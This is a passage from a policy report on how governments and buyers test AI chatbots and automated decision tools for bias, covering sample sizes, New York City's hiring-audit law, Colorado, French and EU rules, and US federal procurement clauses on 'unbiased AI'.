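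Such proofs do not currently work for large language models. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the proofs require access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models don't provide, and that the calculated ranges are too loose in large networks to be conclusive. Randomized smoothing, a related method, needs no such access, but *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the resulting guarantee applies only to a modified version of the model that costs orders of magnitude more to run. More fundamentally, Chaudhary and colleagues expect that some prompt will always produce a biased answer, in which case a guarantee covering every prompt would be false and no method could prove it.

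The city could still get a partial proof by having an ordinary program apply the income limits, without giving it the resident's name or gender. The language model would only extract the facts and explain the result, and those steps would need a statistical test.

### What the testing costs

The table shows roughly how many answers each commitment needs. Except in the last three rows, the figures assume no true gap, a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing and an 80 percent chance of passing each comparison. The unpaired and per-case rows also assume that half the answers are favorable.

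| Commitment | Testing needed | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups within 5 points | 1,700 different cases per group | 3,400 |
| Two groups within 2 points | 10,700 different cases per group | 21,400 |
| Two groups within 2 points, paired test | 2,850 pairs, if the flip rate is 13.3 percent | 5,700 |
| Each of 80 combinations of group and language within 5 points | 1,700 cases per combination | 137,000 |
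| Each of 80 combinations within 2 points | 10,700 cases per combination | 856,000 |
| Each of 500 borderline households within 17 points | 150 runs of both versions | 150,000 |
| At least 99.6 percent of pairs unbiased, for one distribution of prompts | 1,000 random pairs, all unbiased | 2,000 |
| A serious failure in fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers | No failures | 3,000 |
| A serious failure in fewer than 1 in 10 million answers | No failures | 30 million |

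A program can generate thousands of answers with little effort, but grading them for completeness may take much more. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines human and AI graders. People grade a small sample, which shows how often the AI grader catches bad answers and how often it wrongly flags good ones. The AI then grades a large sample, and the pass mark becomes stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those two rates.

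Suppose the contract allows at most 10 percent bad answers. Caseworkers grade 500 answers, of which 50 are bad, and an AI grader grades another 10,000. If the AI grader catches 90 percent of bad answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of good ones, the chatbot passes if its estimated share of bad answers is below about 7.9 percent. With the caseworkers' grades alone, the pass mark would be 7.8 percent, so the extra 10,000 grades barely raise it. A grader that catches 95 percent of bad answers and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones would raise the pass mark to about 8.9 percent, so the city may gain more from a better grader than from a larger test.

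The choice of grader adds uncertainty that the usual formulas leave out. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that omitting differences between AI graders and between wordings of the grading instructions made standard errors 53 to 70 percent too small. Collecting more answers made the problem worse, because the confidence interval narrowed around a figure that still depended on one grader.

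### Who should choose the margin

Statistics can show how many answers are needed to test a margin, but not which margin is acceptable. *baymedr*, a paper on statistical software for clinical trials, leaves that choice to experts in the field or to regulatory guidelines. Researchers who test language models often choose a margin for reasons that have little to do with harm. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gaps between better and worse groups of models were 30 to 48 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human graders typically disagree by more than that. These choices are sensible for research, but they don't establish what margin is acceptable when a resident could lose a housing grant.

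Watson and colleagues suggest judging a gap by the number of people it affects. If a model detects 95 of 100 cancers in one group and 76 of 100 in another, the ratio is 0.8, which just meets the four-fifths rule, a guideline that American regulators use for hiring. Yet few doctors would accept missing 19 more cancers in the second group. For the benefits chatbot, if 20,000 women a year ask about the housing grant, a 2-point gap means 400 of them get a less favorable answer than a man would. The city can ask caseworkers and residents whether that is tolerable and what happens to a family that is wrongly told no.

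The margin should also be in percentage points, because a ratio depends on whether the tester counts successes or errors. If the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time for men and 75 percent for women, the ratio of correct answers is 0.83, which sounds close to equal, but the ratio of wrong answers is 2.5.

The supplier should not choose the margin, since a wider one is cheaper to test and easier to meet. The supplier can say what each option would cost, and the city may reasonably accept 5 points instead of 2 if the stricter test would use up the money for improving the chatbot. A regulator is better placed to set a minimum standard for all cities, because a small city has little bargaining power and may not employ a statistician. Whoever decides should publish the margin and the reasons before anyone runs the test. Otherwise the parties could see a gap of 4 points and then claim they had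 intended a margin of 5.

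## What regulators already make companies test

Several regulators already make companies test automated decisions for bias, though regulators seldom set a margin like the one the city needs. New York City has enforced annual audits of hiring software since July 2023. Colorado and France are working out how financial companies should test their models. From December 2027, the EU will require testing of many systems that affect jobs, credit and public benefits.

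### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 forbids employers and employment agencies to use an automated employment decision tool, such as software that scores résumés, unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the employer, not the vendor that built the tool, is responsible for making sure the audit is done. A vendor may hire an auditor and pass the results to its customers. The auditor may not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either, but auditors do not need the city's approval.

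DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets out the calculation. For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor works out the share selected from each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. Then

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

The table shows three of the 14 combined groups in the department's own example, a tool that screens résumés and schedules interviews.

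| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.81 |
| Native American women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.79 |

Under the four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally regard an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The tool passes for Black men, but their ratio would have been 0.797 if it had selected one fewer of them. It fails for Native American women, but one more selection would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

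The four-fifths rule also doesn't account for chance. It passes the gap between white and Black men, though chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 2 percent of the time, and fails the gap for Native American women, which chance could match more than a third of the time.

An auditor could leave out the failing ratio, because the city lets auditors omit ratios for groups that make up less than 2 percent of the data. The auditor would have to justify the omission and still report the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

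For a tool that scores applicants, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. An employer may use a very different cutoff. If it interviews only the top 5 percent, two groups could be equally likely to score above the median while nearly all the interviews go to one of them.

The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website, giving the audit's date, the source of the data, the number of applicants whose sex or race is unknown, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. In the department's second example, Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores "culture fit", and the employer could keep using it under that law. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, but a different city agency enforces them.

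### What the published audits leave out

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analyzed all 116 audits they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. In 53 percent, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. Because an audit contains many ratios, this can happen even when low ratios are rare. They cite an earlier collection of 13 audit reports in which 96 percent of the 386 ratios were above 0.8. If 4 percent of ratios fall below 0.8 independently of one another, about 70 percent of audits with 30 ratios would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

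Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants have no recorded group. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that

s / (n + x) ≤ the group's true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

The department's résumé example has 250 applicants of unknown race or sex. The tool selected 170 of 390 known Black applicants, which gives an impact ratio of 0.84 compared with white applicants. In the extreme case that all 250 unknown applicants were Black, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Across the published audits, 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8 under the same extreme assumption, and 28 percent if the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones.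 Auditors can't estimate the missing data, because the city forbids them to infer an applicant's race or sex.

If an employer has too little data from real use, the auditor may use test data, and the city sets no requirements for that data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. These scores will usually differ little between groups, regardless of how the real tool scores applicants. Gerchick and colleagues also found test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

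Auditors may also pool data from several employers, even when those employers were hiring for different jobs. An employer with an unusually high cutoff can therefore post an audit that mostly describes other companies' hiring. The researchers could not identify the job in 62 percent of the audits. The lack of version numbers also made it hard to tell whether a tool had changed from one year to the next. Some employers replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address.

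The law sets no minimum standard for how well the software picks applicants, so software that picked at random would probably get excellent ratios. The law also doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Employers decide whether the law covers them

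The city's rule covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If an employer gives a software score 30 percent of the weight, and gives experience and a recruiter's opinion 35 percent each, the law doesn't apply, even though the score could still determine which applicants get an interview.

The employer decides for itself whether it is covered and doesn't have to report its decision to anyone. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered". An employer that decides it isn't covered doesn't have to pay for an audit or risk publishing evidence that a rejected applicant can use against it, unless the city investigates and disagrees.

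For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers in the law's early months and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. Outsiders couldn't tell whether each of the other employers had broken the law, used no such tool or decided that its tool was exempt. The later search by Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, although nearly all of these companies use software to track applicants. Such software doesn't always score people, so this figure doesn't show how many companies broke the law either.

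Even where audits existed, job seekers could not be expected to find or use them, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*.

The New York State Comptroller, a separate office from the city comptroller who examined the MyCity chatbot, audited the law's enforcement in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the results. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department.

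Six months earlier, Mayuga (2025), then head of the department, had told the city council in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* that the department had not received many complaints. That is weak evidence of compliance if most calls are misrouted and applicants don't know that an audit should exist. Mayuga also said that the department had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to build it.

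Enforcement may now improve. The department accepted most of the state's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has a more aggressive commissioner, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. With more staff, the department can find missing audits and challenge employers that claim to be exempt, but this law still does not let it stop employers from using a tool with a poor ratio.

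### Insurers and lenders

Colorado has gone further for insurance, with a 2021 law that forbids insurers from using outside consumer data, such as credit histories, or algorithms built on such data, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and other characteristics. Since November 2023 the state has required life insurers to document how they oversee and test such systems, and in October 2025 it extended the requirement to car and health insurers.

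In September 2023, the state's insurance division published a draft rule on quantitative testing that shows what a numerical standard might look like. The division had still not adopted the rule when it extended the documentation duty. Under the draft, a life insurer would estimate each applicant's race from their name and address, then compare other groups' approval rates with those of white applicants, after allowing for factors such as age and type of policy. If a gap was statistically significant and at least 5 percentage points, the insurer would have to find out whether the outside data contributed to it. For premiums, the trigger was a difference of 5 percent.

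The draft at least contains a number, but it also requires gaps to be statistically significant, which favors insurers with little data in a way an equivalence test would not. If a small insurer approved 80 of 100 white applicants and 16 of 25 Black applicants, the 16-point gap would not be significant even without adjusting for age or policy, and the insurer would not have to look further.

Colorado's draft also relies on estimating race from names and addresses, a kind of estimate that New York forbids. These estimates are often unreliable for individuals, and the errors can obscure a real gap between groups. New York avoids those errors, but its audits are missing a lot of data on race. For insurers that have never recorded race, an estimate with a stated error rate is probably more useful than no data.

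The French financial supervisor has so far avoided setting fixed numbers. *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, its July 2026 discussion paper (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), argues that AI has made the industry's traditional safeguard largely obsolete. Banks and insurers used to leave characteristics such as ethnic origin out of their models, but a model with enough other data can now reconstruct them.

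Chhun and colleagues describe three families of measures that compare groups:

- Independence requires the same share of favorable decisions in each group.
- Separation requires the same error rates.
- Sufficiency requires a decision to be equally reliable for each group, so that approved borrowers default equally often.

No model can satisfy all three if the groups' real risk differs. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a loan, and 900 in the first group and 800 in the second would repay it. In both groups, a lender approves 90 percent of those who would repay and 20 percent of those who would default. Separation holds, but the lender approves 83 percent of the first group and 76 percent of the second, so independence fails. Among approved borrowers, 2.4 percent of the first group and 5.3 percent of the second default, so sufficiency fails too.

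Someone therefore has to choose, and Chhun and colleagues want a company's leadership to set explicit objectives, document its choices and account for statistical uncertainty, rather than leave the decision to the modeling team. They give reference points for choosing measures and thresholds but say nobody can fully standardize these decisions. The banks and insurers that joined the supervisor's workshops in 2025 had hoped for more precise rules. The paper is open to consultation and does not state the supervisor's official position.

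It also cautions that tests designed for traditional scoring models don't transfer directly to generative AI, which produces text instead of a score. The supervisor's staff know of methods for testing generative AI, but French financial companies don't yet use it widely for decisions that raise major fairness concerns.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act places its main testing duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. A provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The benefits chatbot's provider would probably be the reseller. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits. A chatbot that only gives advice might not count as high-risk, but one that uses a resident's income to tell her that she probably doesn't qualify comes close to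 evaluating her eligibility.

A provider can claim an exemption for a system on the list if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it only prepares material for a human decision. It can't claim one if the system profiles people, which includes using personal data to assess their economic situation. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system. In New York, by contrast, there is no public record of which employers consider themselves exempt.

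Several of the act's requirements bear on consistency:

- **Data.** The provider must examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people on whom the deployer will use the system.
- **Accuracy.** The system must be appropriately accurate for its purpose. The provider must state the level of accuracy in the instructions for use, and its technical documentation must cover accuracy for specific groups.
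- **Robustness.** The system must cope as well as possible with errors and inconsistencies, including those that arise when people use it.
- **Testing.** The provider must test against measures and thresholds that it has defined in advance.

The act also requires high-risk systems to perform "consistently" throughout their lifecycle, which means over time, not across people. A chatbot that is right 90 percent of the time in German and 75 percent in Turkish could meet that requirement by staying at those levels for years. The documentation on specific groups might reveal the gap, but the act doesn't limit how large it can be.

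Legislators deliberately loosened some of this wording. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, note that early drafts required data to be free of errors, while the final text requires this only "to the best extent possible". They see the change as a recognition that bias depends on context and that no developer can remove all of it.

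For most uses on the list, including benefits, hiring and credit, the provider assesses its own compliance. It compiles the technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the system. The law requires an outside assessor mainly for certain biometric systems and for products, such as medical devices, that already need outside approval. National authorities can demand the documentation later and can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, so the city would want to know whether a change of model version counts as one.

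Technical standards are supposed to turn these general duties into specific tests. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their original 2025 deadline. Their first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October 2025, and they have been working on separate standards for bias, data quality, and accuracy and robustness. Without a listed standard, each provider has to decide how much testing is enough.

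The delay was a main reason the EU postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Under the 2026 amendments, they apply from December 2, 2027 to the listed uses, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The benefits chatbot's provider will therefore not have to run these tests under European law for another year, although the non-discrimination laws already apply.

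### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company can't compare outcomes by ethnic origin unless it knows or estimates people's ethnic origin. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing data on ethnic origin, health, religion and sexual orientation. The prohibition doesn't cover sex or age, so a company can test for differences between men and women, or between age groups, under the ordinary privacy rules.

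The AI Act makes an exception that lets providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when strictly necessary. The provider must first show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must then restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The 2026 amendments kept the strict necessity test but extended the exception to deployers and to systems outside the high-risk list.

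These conditions favor paired tests. The city's 1,000 household descriptions are synthetic, so the tester can vary a resident's apparent ethnic origin without knowing anything about a real person. A provider would probably have to try this before it asked residents about their origin. The ban on sharing data on their origin could also mean that an independent auditor has to work inside the provider's own systems.

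### Outcome audits and paired tests

New York's audits and Colorado's draft both compare outcomes across groups. These comparisons can catch proxies that a paired test misses, such as the chatbot's rule about ZIP codes. But they can't show what caused a gap, and an impact ratio can be misleading for benefits advice.

Suppose 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men who ask about the housing grant qualify for it, perhaps because more of the women are raising children alone. A chatbot that never made a mistake would have an impact ratio of 0.67 for men and would fail the four-fifths rule. To reach 0.8, it would have to tell another 8 men in every 100 that they qualify when they don't.

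A better outcome measure for the city is the error rate, which corresponds to separation in the French paper. Caseworkers could review a random sample of real conversations, decide who qualified, and compare how often the chatbot wrongly said no to men and to women. This would require far fewer assumptions than an impact ratio but take more staff time.

The four-fifths rule is also more lenient than the city's contract. If half of one group gets a favorable answer, the rule allows a gap of 10 points, five times the limit in the specification. That suits the rule's original purpose of helping officials decide which employers to investigate, but a supplier that stayed above 0.8 would not have shown that its system treats people alike.

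Regulators can check paired tests more easily than impact ratios. New York's officials need an employer's records of who applied and who advanced to verify its impact ratios, but they could verify a paired test by sending the chatbot their own pairs of questions and comparing the answers. A supplier would then find it much harder to pass with random or carefully selected data.

### Why one threshold does not fit a general-purpose model

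A hiring tool has one main use, but a language model may screen applicants in one office and translate old deeds in another. Raman and colleagues argue that regulators can't set a sensible fairness threshold, such as selection rates within 80 percent of each other, for a model whose uses they don't know. What counts as a representative dataset also depends on the use.

A correction that helps in one setting can do harm in another. For example, a model trained never to produce racist language may be less useful for finding clauses in property deeds that once barred people of certain races from owning a home. Researchers also can't yet reliably predict how a developer's training choices will affect fairness in a particular service.

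Raman and colleagues therefore want regulators to require information instead of results, with different duties for companies that supply models and those that deploy them. Suppliers should study how their development choices affect bias, and disclose who uses their models and for what. Without this, a supplier and a deployer can each blame the other when a service discriminates. Disclosure would also show when many services depend on one model, in which case a person might face the same bias when applying for a job, a loan and a flat.

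Deployers should disclose how they use a model, how it personalizes answers and which groups its users belong to. They could share the information about groups only with auditors and agencies, since some people, such as noncitizens, may be at risk if they reveal who they are. Deployers should also have both their own staff and outside evaluators assess the system before and after launch, using both realistic and artificial data.

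Raman and colleagues would rely mainly on data from real use, with paired tests as a supplement. They warn that swapping an attribute in a text can produce absurd comparisons, and they cite a test that confused nationality with race. Data from real use is a sensible way to find out whom a system harms, but a supplier has little control over who uses the chatbot or what they ask, so it can more fairly promise a result on agreed test pairs.

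Their objection to thresholds is much weaker when a model is used for a specific job. They accept that laws for a particular field might limit outcomes, and the benefits chatbot serves one city under known rules. A regulator could reasonably require the model's developer to disclose and evaluate, and require the finished chatbot to meet a numerical limit.

### Should the law require consistency?

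The best argument for a legal requirement is that residents don't negotiate the contract. A city can demand equal answers in Spanish, but if it doesn't, its residents get whatever the supplier offers. A legal minimum would protect residents of every city and stop suppliers that skip the testing from underbidding those that pay for it. It would add most where existing law offers little protection, as is the case for language in most of the United States.

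The cost would fall hardest on suppliers with few customers, because a paired test that supports a 2-point limit for gender takes thousands of answers however many customers the supplier has. Raman and colleagues warn that badly designed fairness rules can entrench large companies for this reason. They suggest scaling duties according to the company's resources, how severe the harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how many people it reaches and which groups bear the harm.

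Small suppliers should not get a looser limit, because a family that loses a housing grant is no better off if the supplier was small. A regulator could instead require them to test fewer features, such as gender and the most common second language. It could also write and translate test cases for benefits that many cities administer, which would remove much of the cost. It would have to keep some cases secret so that suppliers couldn't train their systems to pass.

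New York's experience suggests that audits for show are a serious risk. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when the group data for most applicants were missing, and they found no audit in which it reported a failure. A company can use such a certificate to reassure customers without learning much about its tool. The same could easily happen with consistency tests unless the law, like a good contract, specified the identity cues and how to draw the cases.

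Gerchick and colleagues recommend that companies send every audit to the enforcing agency, with the tool's version number, and that the agency publish them all in one place. If a system fails, the company should also have to change it or stop it from giving the advice in question, since New York's law requires nothing after a bad result.

A general duty to "behave consistently" would probably repeat New York's mistakes, because each company would decide what that meant. A narrow duty for systems that advise on or decide benefits, jobs, credit and housing is more promising. It would need an agency with the staff to run its own paired tests, but New York didn't give its enforcing department the expertise or budget for much simpler work.

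## The US government's attempt to require unbiased language models

A government that buys a lot of software can require certain behavior from suppliers without passing a law, and the US federal government has tried this with political bias. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The order's examples of the problem include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. Over the next 15 months, agencies tried to turn the principles into contract terms. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies buy through, wrote three versions of its clause, and the third requires much less than the second.

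### Two principles and a request for documents

In memorandum M-26-04, dated December 11, 2025, Vought told agencies how to apply the order. The truth-seeking principle requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas". Developers also must not intentionally build partisan judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them.

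The word "intentionally" makes this rule hard to test. A test can show that a model's answers lean one way, but not whether anyone intended that, since a model can pick up a slant from its training data. The rule also makes an exception for visible judgments, so neutrality is partly a matter of disclosure. A developer that publishes its instructions to the model might comply even if some readers find those instructions partisan.

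The memorandum's practical demands are modest. Agencies must request four things from a vendor:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a summary of the model, system or data, which often covers training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that wants more assurance, for instance because the public will use the model, can also ask about system prompts, filters and the vendor's own bias tests. Vought gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example of such a test, and says agencies will sometimes need scores that compare results across languages. But the memorandum doesn't specify how large a gap between languages or political sides is acceptable.

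Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out that the guidance does not bar agencies from buying any particular model. It mostly requires disclosure, the weakest of the four commitments that the city could get from its reseller. Agencies should label these requirements as material to payment, which gives the disclosure some force. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly misleads the government about a material requirement can owe three times the government's loss. The memorandum expires two years after its date unless the budget director extends it, so a five-year contract could outlast the policy.

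### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department asked for considerably more in Acquisition Letter 2026-05, issued on May 8, 2026. The letter includes a clause for contracts in which AI is a main part of the purchase, but the clause does not yet apply to the contracts under which outside organizations run most of the department's national laboratories.

Under this clause, the contractor "will ensure" that the system's default answers do not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint. The contractor must also test for systematic ideological, demographic or viewpoint bias, using prompt pairs where feasible, and verify compliance every year. By including demographic bias, the clause covers differences between groups of people as well as between political positions, which brings it close to the consistency guarantee the city wants.

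The remedies come in stages. The department sends a written notice, and the contractor gets a set period to correct the problem at its own expense. If the contractor doesn't fix it, the department can withhold payment for the affected work, suspend particular functions, record the failure in the contractor's performance history, or terminate the contract. The city could sensibly copy this sequence, since it wouldn't want to shut down a benefits service over a fault the supplier could fix in a week.

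The clause still contains no number, so two people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the bias was "systematic". It is also unclear about who writes the tests, which it calls "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites". The clause also seems to have the strength of the contractor's promises backwards. The contractor must ensure a result for neutrality, but for accuracy, which is much easier to measure because a tester can check it against known facts, it warrants only that it used "reasonably designed processes".

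### Three versions of GSA's clause

GSA's clause could apply to far more contracts than the Energy Department's, possibly including the city's. Federal law lets state and local governments buy information technology through GSA, and GSA's March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, defined "Government" broadly enough to include them.

The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the two principles. It was stricter than the executive order in one respect, because it banned intentional ideological judgments even when users could see them. Its example of a dogma was diversity, equity and inclusion, which is an odd choice for a neutrality rule because it names only one side's ideas. The draft also prohibited systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's own policies.

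Its testing provisions were better. The government could run automated tests at any time on the system "as deployed and configured for government users", and the contractor had to supply the tools. Testing the deployed system avoids testing a model through one access route and using it through another. The contractor also had to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new models side by side for 30 days before a major change and 15 days before a minor one. An agency could use that time to run the same paired test on both.

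After heavy criticism from industry, GSA published a new draft on June 17, 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026), only the unbiased AI provisions became stricter. The draft removed the qualifier "commercial efforts", so contractors had to ensure compliance. It also listed ways that bias might enter a system, including the choice of training data, the system prompt and the documents the model looks up. GSA dropped the ban on refusals and the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It also added a right to written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

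GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer and released the final text at the end of September. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA had removed most of the language about unbiased AI principles. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure" the model to answer factual questions accurately and objectively.

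| Term | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause, effective October 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the system follows both principles | Ensure that it does | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity |
| Government's tests | Its own benchmarks, at any time, with no duty to disclose them | The same, but it must disclose them if it penalizes a contractor for bias | Automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and other factors |
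| Suspension | Until the contractor fixes the problem | Until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Contractor pays up to a cap that the contracting officer sets | Contractor pays up to 25 percent of the affected order |
| Notice of a change that materially increases bias | Seven days | Seven days | Seven days |

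The final version of the clause applies only when the government is buying AI, not when a contractor uses it internally. It overrides the contractor's terms of service where the two conflict, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. This matters because developers usually promise little in those terms about how their models will behave.

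The contractor's duty became weaker because it no longer includes a promise of neutrality, but the government gained broader power to stop using the system. It can test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend the system whatever the result, so it relies less on proving a breach. This power easily protects a buyer that has other suppliers ready, but it would do much less for a city with one benefits chatbot and no replacement.

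The 25 percent cap limits what the contractor can lose on removal costs. On a $2 million order, the contractor would owe at most $500,000 and can account for that in its price.

All three versions included the notice requirement, but its value depends on testing. In both drafts, the seven days started when the contractor identified the change. A contractor won't identify an increase in bias without measuring it, and even then has to decide what "materially" means. If the clause named a test and a margin, a contractor would know whether a rise from 1 point to 4 requires a notice.

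### What vendors objected to

Vendors disliked being judged by tests they could not see. In *GSA praised for initial changes to AI draft regs* (2026), an industry executive told Federal News Network that the principle was "a very mushy term" and that undisclosed benchmarks would be tough to comply with. The objection to secret questions is weak, because vendors who knew the exact questions could train their models to pass. The executive had a much stronger complaint about the standard, since vendors need to know what is being tested and what counts as passing. GSA could have published the method, the kinds of topics and the margin while keeping the questions secret.

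The June draft would have required the government to reveal its benchmarks when it penalized a contractor for bias. This would have let the contractor contest the result, but it would not have helped contractors find out in advance whether they complied.

Palantir, a software company that sells AI systems to many agencies, objected to the whole approach. At a public session in July, its head of government contracting, Menaka Kalaskar, argued that the terms departed from normal commercial practice and that the notice periods were unworkable for companies that provide software as an online service. FedScoop's *Despite revisions, GSA’s proposed AI acquisition rule still falls short, stakeholders say* (2026) quotes her warning that if the major developers refused GSA's terms, agencies would have to buy the most advanced systems some other way. Palantir has an interest in lighter terms, but the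 warning was credible because few companies make the best models and they have customers other than federal agencies.

Microsoft and Nvidia also had major concerns about the June draft, according to Will (2026) in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*. Their concerns went beyond bias and included the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

A vague standard is more worrying when the buyer may use it as a pretext. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* reported on August 28, 2026 that a federal district judge had found the government's actions against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk, "illegal and baseless". GSA's clause was not yet in force, so the case doesn't show how agencies would apply it. But a vendor reading the June draft that month had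 good reason to ask what would stop an official from ending a contract over an answer they disliked.

### Neutrality and free speech

Civil-liberties and civil-rights groups agreed with vendors that the principles were vague, but worried more about how the government would use that vagueness. EPIC (2026), a privacy organization, joined the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Upturn in asking GSA to remove the principles while keeping the draft's privacy and security protections. They argued that the draft used the terms "historical accuracy" and "objectivity" without explaining how developers should implement or measure them. They said this omission would leave the government to decide which models complied, and could pressure developers to change their models to suit a particular administration.

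American law gives the government considerable freedom to control the speech it pays for. In Rust v. Sullivan (1991), the Supreme Court allowed the government to bar federally funded family planning projects from counseling patients about abortion. By the same reasoning, an agency can surely tell a contractor what the agency's benefits chatbot may say about a benefit program, or forbid the chatbot to recommend a political candidate.

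The government has less freedom to use its money to control what recipients say outside the work it funds. In Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS adopt a policy opposing prostitution. In Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr (1996), a case brought by a trash hauler who had criticized county commissioners, it held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech.

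How these rulings apply to a language model probably depends on where the contractor makes the change. A system prompt for one agency affects only that agency's service. But the final clause also mentions design and training, and a developer is unlikely to train a separate model for each customer with political preferences. If it retrains its main model to satisfy federal officials, the change affects everyone else who uses the model, including the residents who use the city's chatbot. Limiting the duty to the delivered service and its settings would avoid most of this problem.

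The final text eased these fears but did not remove them. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, said that evaluating models for bias is hard to criticize, but that "ideological content could mean very different things to different people". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought that an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though with less opportunity than under earlier drafts.

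There is still a good case for some clause of this kind. Developers choose the training data, the system prompt and the filters, and an agency usually can't see how those choices affect the answers its staff and the public receive. A model that helped either party's supporters more readily than the other's would be unacceptable in a public service. Buying such a model without asking about bias isn't neutral either, because officials then adopt the developer's choices without knowing what they are. The order also doesn't restrict the private market, at least formally, and a vendor that dislikes the terms can decline to sell to the government. The order's weakness is its drafting, which lets whoever is in office set the standard.

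### Measuring part of neutrality with paired prompts

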